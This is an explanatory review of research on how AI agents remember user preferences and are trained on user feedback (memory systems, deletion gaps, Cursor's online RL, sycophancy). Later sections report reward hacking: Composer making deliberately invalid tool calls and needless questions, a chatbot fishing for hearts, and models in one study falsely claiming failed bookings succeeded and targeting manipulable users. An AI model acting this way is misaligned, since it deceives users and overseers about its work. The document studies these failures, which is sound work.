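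An agent may store a rule with the right scope and still not follow it. Zhou and colleagues collected 142 corrections that one person had given to coding agents, and used some of them to test six models on 19 tasks with 29 checks. The models met 31.6% of the person's preferences with no memory and 42.5% with Mem0, a general memory system. Putting all the rules directly in the context raised compliance to 55.0%, and showing only the relevant ones made no real difference (54.0%). Compliance reached 70.1% only when each rule came with explicit criteria and a checker compared the agent's work with them.

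TellOnce therefore prepares a check for each rule where it can. It tests each check on examples that follow the rule, break it or are unrelated to it, and activates the check only if every result is correct. During later tasks, the check can block an action or send the work back for revision.

In the main test, three simulated users corrected the agent during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze its memory and gave it new tasks with no further corrections. One set of tasks involved planning group trips, and the other, ClawArena, gave the agent files that changed as it worked. The table shows how often the agent's response broke at least one of the user's preferences. PGMem was the best of the rival memory systems in every case.

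| Model | Travel, no memory | Travel, PGMem | Travel, TellOnce | ClawArena, no memory | ClawArena, PGMem | ClawArena, TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 13.6% | 99.8% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 12.6% | 100.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% | 98.8% | 88.1% | 68.8% |

The agents did the underlying tasks about as well with TellOnce as without it. TellOnce's lead over PGMem was large in most cases but only three points for GPT-5.6 Sol on travel, where the difference could easily be due to chance. TellOnce also uses extra computation for its checks, and the other systems in the comparison didn't get the same amount.

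In a separate test of scope, the system rejected all 48 instructions meant for a single task and saved 113 of the 120 meant to last. Another 24 were unclear about when they applied, and the system correctly stored none of them. With Claude Haiku 4.5 doing the sorting, it held back on only 18 of the 24. The researchers wrote these instructions in a few fixed patterns, so real remarks would be harder to sort.

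Larger memories are also harder to search. As the number of stored rules grew from 47 to 497, the share of relevant rules that the system found for a task fell from 93% to 80%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the system with users whose preferences change repeatedly over a long period.

### How well current agents follow what they remember

Some preferences are about how the agent should help, such as how much it explains or whether it confirms before acting. Users often reveal these only through their reactions. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated four users who each had 99 sessions with an agent over four months of invented work and home life. They based the users on characters from television comedies but changed the names and places so that models couldn't recognise them. Each user had 14 preferences about how the agent should help,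 some of which differed between work and home, and changed five settings during the four months.

The researchers tested four models with four memory systems. Three search past exchanges for whatever looks most relevant to the user's message. The fourth keeps a running summary in a file, which the agent reads in full. The table shows averages over the models.

| What the agent had | Right choice | Right at both work and home, where they differ | Right both before and after a change |
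|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Three search-based memories | 49.9–50.0% | 19.9–22.2% | 10.8–15.0% |
| File read in full | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| The correct preference | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Random choice would have been right 45.2% of the time, so four months of interaction taught the agents with search-based memories almost nothing about how their users wanted to be helped. The search tended to find earlier tasks that resembled the current one but miss how the user had reacted to them. It found a usable preference in only 7 of 334 inspected cases, compared with 60 of 111 with the file. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder from the agent. One system retrieved the reminder but not the objection, and the agent chose to send reminders freely.

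PAHF also searches by similarity, but its agents learned much more, probably because it stores only notes about preferences and a search has little else to find. Its users also stated their preferences openly, and those preferences were about objects that the request usually mentioned. For example, "Book me a flight to Lyon" is more similar to "Mara wants refundable fares" than to "Mara hates being asked two things at once".

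The file helped agents keep up with changes, but they still got three-quarters of the changed preferences wrong either before or after the change. It also made them somewhat worse at separating work from home. In 26.9% of the cases where a user's work and home preferences differed, the agent applied one of them to both. For example, one user asked the agent to deal with one thing at a time during a personal task, and the agent then did the same at work, where the user wanted related topics organised together.

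Even an agent that has the right preference may not act on it. For the five hardest settings, including brief answers and hidden reasoning, replies were good enough only 60% of the time when the agent had chosen the correct setting. One agent chose to hide its reasoning, then added a section giving three reasons for its choice of day. Li and colleagues attribute such failures to models' default behaviour, which stored notes don't easily override.

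Commercial products may be improving. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* reports that OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's memory in June 2026 after finding that saved memories often went stale and could contradict each other. According to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, the new system scored 71.3% on following preferences in the company's internal tests, up from 55.3% in 2025, and 75.1% on staying accurate as time passes, up from 52.2%.

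A higher adherence score isn't always better for the user. Ding and colleagues observed in June that tests of preference memory reward agents for following preferences more strongly, and that none gave credit for correctly declining to apply a lapsed preference. An agent that always bought Mara refundable tickets, even after her preference changed, would get full marks on a test that measured only adherence. The before-and-after measure used by Li and colleagues partly fills this gap.

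### What users need to see, change and delete

Mara can correct an outdated note only if she knows it exists. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 people who donated their data. ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without a request containing words such as "remember" or "save". Most (84%) were grounded in what the person had said, but the rest weren't clearly so.

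When a system infers preferences in the background, users have a harder time checking what it remembers. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* describes how the 2026 version of the memory feature revises its own entries, so that a plan to visit Singapore in July becomes a past trip once July is over. This saves users from updating the entry, but the system can also revise things it only inferred about them. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that the memory summary shown to users may not include everything ChatGPT can draw on.

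*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) measured the gap between what an assistant's memory page shows and what the assistant reveals when asked. In June and July 2026, the researchers told five commercial assistants about two invented people, checked each memory page, and then asked about each personal detail separately. On average, the share of details revealed by the questions was 21 percentage points higher than the share shown on the page. The gap was 31 points for ChatGPT and zero for Claude.

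Deleting memories didn't always work. After the researchers deleted everything they could, direct questions still recovered details 26.7% of the time from ChatGPT, 23.8% from Copilot and 13.4% from the companion app Replika, but only 0.6% from Claude and never from Gemini. These rates are rough because the study tested only two invented users, and the companies may have changed their products since. Some of the recovered details were about health and family conflict, which a user would have good reason to delete.

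The wording of the controls can mislead people too. According to OpenAI's page, "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a piece of information but doesn't delete its source. Deleting the whole memory leaves past chats in place. *What should AI forget?* (2026) cites research showing that users often misunderstand what deletion does. It also cites a study in which people rated a chatbot with memory more highly when they could see what it remembered than when they couldn't. Users may therefore like a visible memory even if it is inaccurate or incomplete.

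A memory page alone puts the burden on Mara to look through it and spot what has gone out of date. The agent could instead show her a preference at the moment it affects a decision. Her booking might come with the line "Refundable fare, $40 more, because you want these for work trips", followed by controls like these:

| Control | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Not this time | Book the cheap fare and leave the note alone |
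| Change | Let her edit the preference, the trips it covers and the reason |
| Where is this from? | Show her original message and its date, or state that the agent inferred it |
| Delete | Remove the note and stop the agent from inferring it again from old chats |

Showing Mara the extra $40 also gives her a chance to notice that her preference has changed, even when the booking looks successful. The agent only needs to do this for preferences that lead it to spend money or send messages. For deletion to work, the system has to track which conversations each note or summary came from. Otherwise, Mara may delete the note "wants refundable fares" and the agent may write it again after rereading last spring's chats.

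## Training the model on feedback from many users

If the developer trains the model on Mara's complaint about the voucher, every traveller's agent changes. She can't delete that change the way she could delete a note in her own agent's memory. The developer can restore an older version of the model, but that also discards what the model learned from everyone else in the same update.

Training a model on feedback from many users is worthwhile because it changes how the agent behaves for all users. If agents learned only by remembering their own user's feedback, each traveller who wants a cash refund might end up with a ticket that doesn't allow one before their agent started reading the fare rules.

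### Rewarding suggestions that users accept

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, first tried this on a small decision its software makes constantly, whether to show a programmer a suggested edit. Its Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company has a lot of data on what people accept. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how they used this data in 2025.

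Unwanted suggestions distract people, so the model should show nothing when the programmer probably won't accept a suggestion. One solution is a separate filter that scores each suggestion and hides those with low scores. Cursor instead trained the model itself with reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they earn high rewards and less likely if they earn low ones.

Suppose the model should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The developer can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns an average of

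0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward for a suggestion is positive only when p, the probability that the user accepts it, is above 0.25, so a model that maximises its reward will make suggestions above that threshold and none below it. In general, if the reward is a for an accepted suggestion and −b for a rejected one, the threshold is b/(a + b). Rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 would raise it to 0.5. The developer never has to measure the model's confidence. Cursor's actual rewards also depended on the size of a suggestion and the chance to make more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

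The calculation that turns rewards into weight changes needs user reactions to the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new version and collect fresh data, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30. If the 28% is a relative increase, the new model would make 79 suggestions and users would again accept about 30, but reject 49 instead of 70. The model seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion. Users therefore have fewer unwanted suggestions to read, but these figures don't show that the code they accepted was any better.

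A rejection also doesn't tell the model what the programmer wanted instead. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent that learns from the code she eventually writes. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor. Once she moves to another file or changes that surrounding code, the system treats whatever is now between the two parts as the right answer. By then she may have written much more than the model could have suggested at once, so a second model trims the text to what she needed when the suggestion was made. Training on these examples raised the acceptance rate from 25.7% to 35.7%, and acceptance also rose among users outside the company.

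This method assumes that users fix the result until it is right, because they are responsible for it. The assumption is reasonable for a programmer whose code has to run, though programmers also keep code with security flaws. It is less reasonable for Mara, who may keep a voucher ticket only because she hasn't read the terms.

### A coding agent retrained every few hours

Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, the model behind its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

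1. Cursor gives users the current version of the model, called a checkpoint.
2. It collects billions of tokens from their interactions with it.
3. It turns their reactions into rewards.
4. It uses the rewards to adjust the weights.
5. It runs the new version on a set of coding tests to check that nothing has become much worse.
6. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

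Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that these environments can easily simulate the computer but not the person directing the agent, so real users provide a more accurate training signal. But that signal is noisy, and training needs large batches of data to make progress, so a company with few users probably couldn't train this way.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a live A/B test, which gives different versions to different users:

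| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

These improvements are small. If the changes are relative, a complaint rate of 20% of responses would fall to about 19.4%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures resemble the reactions Cursor trains on, so they could improve even if the code didn't. Some users may also have complained less because the agent was faster.

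The cycle works partly because most users react to an edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours. Users would then give feedback less often, but each time they would be judging a finished piece of work.

### How models exploit users' reactions

A reward only approximates what users want, so a model can learn to score well without doing what the reward was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking, and Composer did it in two ways.

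Composer has to call a tool to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the call was invalid, which let Composer avoid the negative reward for failing a task. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a hard task. Trying earns −0.6 on average, so an invalid call, which earns 0, is the better option. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately when it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the training data as negative examples.

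The other trick was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. It learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Asking is often right, and most agents do it too rarely, but this reward never penalised needless questions. In the rule p × L > c, the training treated c, the burden of interrupting the user, as zero. When Cursor's monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, the company changed the reward to stop the decline.

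Tab also gets zero reward for doing nothing, but this causes no trouble because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug and gets an unnecessary question has lost time and still has the bug, so the same reward can make an agent worse.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users, because people who are trying to get work done won't put up with it, whereas in a simulation the model just gets a higher score. This is true of tricks that users can see. But if an agent learned to pick fares that have "refundable" in the name, Mara and many other travellers would approve them without noticing the trick.

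Simple reactions are especially easy to exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. A separate model predicted how likely each response was to get a heart, and training combined this prediction with scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a version trained with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than one trained without them. Tripling the weight raised the gain to 28%.

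But users often send a heart to end a conversation warmly, and when training gave hearts a large weight, the model learned to add lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Its helpfulness score fell further as that weight rose. The model also became less safe, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, even when the refusal is justified.

Developers can sometimes detect this kind of failure by scoring the model in two ways. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters for social chat. Version 12 looked like a big improvement according to a scoring model trained on conversations with the public, which preferred its responses 70.7% of the time. Successful versions usually got 50–65%. A second scoring model, trained on internal conversations, preferred version 12's responses only 43.7% of the time, and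 in a live test the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The chat model had apparently learned the quirks of the first scoring model.

Nie and colleagues now treat a score above 65%, or a large gap between the scorers, as a warning. They found data on users' behaviour too noisy to be the main reward, even after heavy filtering. They relied mostly on trained annotators' judgements and used two user signals, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation, to help select training examples.

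### Learning from the user's next message

A heart or a rejected edit applies to a whole response, but a user's reply often shows which part was wrong. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the model's own ability to understand that reply. They show the model the same conversation with the user's next message added, and check how likely it now finds each token of its original response. For the i-th token, they calculate

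A<sub>i</sub> = log [π(y<sub>i</sub> | x, o, y<sub>&lt;i</sub>) / π(y<sub>i</sub> | x, y<sub>&lt;i</sub>)].

Here x is the conversation so far, y<sub>i</sub> is the token, y<sub>&lt;i</sub> is the part of the response before it, and o is the user's next message. The two values of π are the model's probabilities for the token with and without that message. Training makes the token more likely if its advantage, A<sub>i</sub>, is positive and less likely if A<sub>i</sub> is negative. The method is a form of self-distillation, because the model learns to behave without the message as it would have behaved with it.

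In one example, a user asks, "Is water wet?" and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects to the extra words. Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6 originally, but gives it 0.06 with the objection in its context. The comma's advantage is log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3, so training makes it much less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.80 to 0.84, its advantage is about 0.05, so training barely changes it. The model learns to stop after "YES" without anyone having to write the correct response. A thumbs-down would have penalized the correct "YES" along with the extra words.

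When the next message is unrelated to the response, the probabilities hardly change. For example, if a user gets a draft email and then asks for the product of two numbers, the advantages are close to zero and the model learns almost nothing from the exchange.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations that contained signs of feedback. The table shows scores before and after training. In AlpacaEval, an automated judge compares responses. IFEval tests whether models follow instructions, and the hard prompts are mostly mathematics and coding.

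| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Most of the gains are small. The smallest model gained the most on AlpacaEval but was the only one to get worse on the hard prompts. The researchers suggest that the method works best when a model can reliably interpret what users mean. Better data also helped. When they trained Qwen3-8B on randomly chosen conversations, it reached only 50.7 on AlpacaEval and fell from 14.0 to 13.4 on the hard prompts.

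Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the responses in the conversations, which older GPT models had written, cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from copying those responses.

Further feedback can also reverse what a model has learned. In another experiment, a simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted. But she was the model's only user. If Mara stopped wanting refundable fares, a shared model would be unlikely to change unless many other travellers did the same.

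Cursor uses a related technique for long tasks. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) gives the example of an agent calling a nonexistent tool. One such error among hundreds of calls barely affects the reward for the whole task, so Cursor adds a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to act without the hint as it would with it. For Mara's booking, the hint at step 12 might be "open the fare rules before treating a fare as refundable", but someone would first have to trace her complaint to that step.

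### Choosing which feedback to learn from

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, has the model use a user's criticism to rewrite its response, rather than look again at the old one as in self-distillation. A scoring model discards any rewrites that are worse than the original, and training teaches the model to prefer the remaining rewrites to the originals. The training also includes a short description of each user's preferences, which a model writes from their past conversations.

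An automated judge compared the trained model's responses with ChatGPT's original ones. It preferred the trained model's responses 52.0% of the time, up from 32.5% before training. A model trained on responses rewritten without the users' criticism reached 46.3%, so most of the gain didn't depend on what users had said. Their criticism added 5.7 percentage points.

Filtering also raised the gain from 2.5 points to 23.4 in a comparison of versions of the method. The discarded material included harmful feedback and feedback that contradicted the user's earlier request.

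A quality filter doesn't determine how widely a correction should apply. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, published in August, address this with a system called SLIFT. It splits each message into separate remarks and labels each by its relation to the original task. Here is how it might label three remarks from Mara:

| Label | Meaning | Mara's remark |
|---|---|---|
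| Fix | Every fully correct response must satisfy it | "I asked for a cash refund, and this is a voucher" |
| Spec | It fits the task, but a correct response could leave it out | "An aisle seat would have been nice" |
| Null | It gives no clear guidance on the original task | "Can you find me a hotel too?" |

The system trains two small add-ons for the same base model. One learns from the Fix remarks by self-distillation and changes the model's default behaviour. The other learns from the Spec remarks. Given the task and the draft response, it either leaves the draft unchanged or proposes a refinement. Null remarks have no effect.

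In a sample of real feedback, SLIFT labelled 19.4% of remarks as Fix, 42.9% as Spec and 37.7% as Null. A developer who trained on all the feedback would therefore be training mostly on remarks that shouldn't change the model's default behaviour.

On a test with simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while self-distillation from whole messages raised it to 49.6. Four systems that stored the feedback in memory scored between 43.0 and 47.5, below the original 49.2. However, the test used new requests and didn't measure how well the systems retained one person's preferences. With a second model, training a single add-on on both Fix and Spec remarks lowered the score from 53.2 to 51.1, so separating them seems to help.

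Real users gave specific, usable feedback on 50.4% of tasks, compared with 97.0% for simulated users. When Li and colleagues trained the second model on real feedback, its win rate against the responses in the original conversations rose by only about one percentage point.

SLIFT also has no information about who the user is. It can learn that people who ask for a certain kind of explanation usually like an analogy, but not that Mara likes aisle seats. Her agent should still keep that preference in its memory.

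### When learning from users makes a model worse

Researchers usually test these methods after one or a few rounds of training. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed small models for up to a year. Each model worked on 30 tasks a day for simulated users and trained every night on the attempts that a judge accepted as successful.

In a simulated online shop, models that learned from the true outcomes rose from 13 points out of 100 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own work, and could see the user's reaction, peaked at 52 around day 6. They had fallen back to their starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5.

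Kongsilp then had a separate model do the judging, using only the user's request and reaction. This went badly when the simulated users were polite. On the first night of three of the five runs, the judge mistook thanks after a failed attempt for approval, and the model being trained then stopped buying things almost entirely. In one case it had bought nothing, and the user left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!"

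With a stricter judge that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, four of five runs scored 53–60 on day 14 but fell to 9–22 by day 60. Failed attempts made up no more than 10% of what these runs had learned from, so learning from failures doesn't easily explain the decline. They learned from only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp hasn't tested whether that was the cause.

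Reading feedback carefully can't help if users don't know whether the agent succeeded. In a customer service test, customers couldn't see the database that showed whether the agent had made the right change. They thanked it sincerely and the judge understood them correctly, but only 20% of the conversations it accepted had been successful. In 30 days, the larger of two models went from completing 23% of tasks to 4%. Even learning from true outcomes reduced its score to 13%. About three-quarters of those examples came from airline tasks, which the model already did relatively well, and it got worse at the others.

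These experiments used tiny models, simulated users and only three to five runs per condition. A few wrong lessons would also do less damage in a model that learns from millions of people. But pooling feedback cancels out only the errors that differ from user to user. If most travellers thank the agent before reading the refund terms, a model trained on more data will learn the same mistake more firmly. Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do later, such as cancelling a booking or returning a purchase, because people don't do these things out of politeness. Mara's attempt to get her money back would be better evidence than her thanks.

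### Consent, sabotage and minority preferences

To train on Mara's bookings, a developer may need her messages, her calendar and her clients' names. Liu and colleagues warn that training on conversations can leak private information. Nie and colleagues describe automated checks that remove identifying details before annotators see a conversation or the model trains on it. These checks might remove a client's name but leave "the merger meeting in Lyon", which a competitor could recognise.

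Kleine Buening and colleagues write that training on interactions requires transparency and consent. Mara may want her agent to remember that she prefers refundable fares without wanting her messages to shape a product that everyone uses, so the developer should ask her about each separately. It should also explain that if she later withdraws consent, it can stop using her data but can't easily remove what released models have already learned from it. Her clients never had a choice. Training a small model on her own device, the setting that Kongsilp studied, would keep the data private, but other travellers wouldn't benefit from her complaint.

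Some users may also give false feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that users with no special access could use the rating buttons to change a model's behaviour for everyone, even when honest ratings diluted theirs. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that self-distillation can't by itself distinguish hostile feedback from honest feedback. A developer can limit how much any one account contributes and test each version before release, though tests will miss changes they weren't designed to detect.

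Training on honest feedback can still leave some users worse off. Suppose 80% of travellers want refundable fares and 20% want the cheapest, and the agent can't tell them apart. Its reward is 1 for choosing the right kind of fare and −1 for choosing the wrong kind. Always choosing refundable gives an average reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Choosing refundable 80% of the time and cheapest 20% of the time, to match demand, is right in only 68% of cases and averages 0.36. Training therefore favours always choosing refundable fares, which is wrong every time for the 20% of users who want the cheapest.

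Real users differ in their preferences. Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 chatbot users and found that 49.9% liked long, informative responses and 36.0% liked concise ones. On tone, 84.5% preferred serious responses and 4.9% preferred casual ones.

Developers can stop the most active users from dominating the data. Nie and colleagues capped each AI character at 3% of the training conversations, however popular it was. Jin and colleagues got better results with data from 1,268 users than with the same amount from 10. But even perfectly balanced data can't satisfy both groups of travellers if the model has to treat them alike.

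The model needs information about the person it is working for. When Jin and colleagues gave their trained model a description of the user's preferences, the judge preferred its responses for personal fit 62.5% of the time, up from 54.6%. Its score for following instructions fell slightly, from 45.5% to 44.5%. Training on many users' feedback then teaches the model how to use preferences, and each user's own preferences stay in a note that the user can change or delete.

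## When user feedback teaches the system to please

A model that can adapt to what each user likes can also learn sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Training on feedback can encourage this because people rate what they can see at the time. Mara sees the message "Refundable ticket booked" at once, but she won't see the refund unless she cancels.

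### How ratings reward seeming good

Suppose the agent bought the voucher ticket because it found nothing better. If it explains this, Mara is a little disappointed and gives it 3 out of 5. If it writes only "Refundable ticket booked", she gives it 5, or 1 if she notices the terms before rating. If a share q of travellers notice in time, the vague message earns an average of

5(1 − q) + q = 5 − 4q.

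That is more than 3 when q is below one half. Training on these ratings would favour the vague message even if 40% of travellers caught the problem. Correcting for who responds wouldn't help, because the same thing would happen if every traveller left a rating. Cursor could stop Composer's needless questions by changing its reward formula, but here the error is in the ratings themselves.

Because a user may be right, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when it is inappropriate, such as when a chatbot endorses a false claim. The researchers, most of them at Meta, also examined three collections of human choices between chatbot responses. In one, people preferred the more agreeable response 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were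 8.6 and 1.5 points. The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate.

People's preference for agreement thus looks weaker than the usual explanation of sycophancy assumes, but it varies with the setting. When users made mistaken moral claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries, participants favoured the less agreeable response by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these choices, so their results don't show how much training would magnify a small bias.

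### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models by scoring responses with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the thumbs signal probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

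Changes that look harmless separately can combine to make a system more flattering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a frank response 0.4 points above a flattering one, and three new changes each shift the scores by 0.15 towards the flattering one. The frank response still wins with any one or two of the changes, so a developer who tested each separately would see no reversal. With all three, the flattering response leads by 0.05, and training makes it more likely.

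In offline tests, which run a model on prepared prompts, the combined update generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, those ratings can't reveal that a model has become too flattering. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

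The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good.

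OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had changed several things at once and didn't report their separate effects, so the thumbs signal probably contributed, but this hasn't been proven. The case also concerns a chatbot that encouraged people, not an agent that acted for them.

### Learning whom to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model is trained directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used small models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the feedback. Three of their four kinds of task involved only conversation, and in the fourth the model acted through a booking tool.

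The booking tool always returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A false confirmation is more serious for Mara than a compliment, because she could arrive at the airport without a ticket. The model also learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

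In one of the conversation tasks, users wanted a chatbot's support for harmful plans, such as taking drugs. In one version, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging them. The model learned to encourage those users while giving almost everyone else appropriate advice. This targeting earns the most reward, because encouraging everybody would please only 2% of users and encouraging nobody would please only 98%. A shared model has to disappoint a minority of users unless it can tell users apart, in which case it may learn to exploit a minority instead.

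Standard tests mostly missed the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as before on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were easy to sway, the differences disappeared. A general test may not include the cues that trigger the behaviour, and a problem that affects one user in fifty barely changes the average score.

The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in real products. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble, and the models were small even for 2024. But the booking result depends mainly on users being unable to see whether a tool call worked, which is common. Kongsilp's simulated customers couldn't see this either.

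### Whether flattery earns trust

Sycophancy can make people trust a system more, so their ratings may not correct it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this increase in trust in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined being in a conflict where online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

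The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the response was sycophantic.

| Rating | First imagined conflict study | Second imagined conflict study | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
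| Trust in its source's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its source's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, sycophancy left people about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". In the second study, people who believed a human had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed it came from an AI, but sycophancy influenced both groups' judgement about equally.

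These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference in trust may come from people disliking criticism rather than from flattery raising their trust. Each participant also had only one session, so the results don't show whether the extra trust lasts.

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) found that sycophancy lowered trust. One hundred people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. They had to consult a chatbot for the first question and could decide whether to use it for the others. Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers throughout. Only 29 of the 50 with a chatbot designed to agree with them did the same.

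The gap in behaviour is large, but Carro excluded 41% of the original participants, including some who had followed the instructions but whose sycophantic chatbot had given an accurate answer instead of agreeing with them. Excluding them could make the two groups less comparable. Self-reported trust in the sycophantic chatbot fell significantly only among people who had learned the correct answers. Some of the others relied on its answers to all three questions even though they described it as unreliable.

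In Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, the effect depended on how the chatbot agreed. The researchers had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of a chatbot. It either paid compliments or kept a neutral tone, and it either shifted towards the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides. People then rated how authentic it seemed, from 1 to 7:

| | Presented both sides | Shifted towards the user |
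|---|---|---|
| **Paid compliments** | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| **Neutral tone** | 3.71 | 4.09 |

A change of opinion seemed less authentic when it came with praise. This effect was small, explaining about 2% of the variation in authenticity that the other factors left unexplained. Higher authenticity went with higher trust. Compliments also increased trust separately, by making the chatbot feel more like a person.

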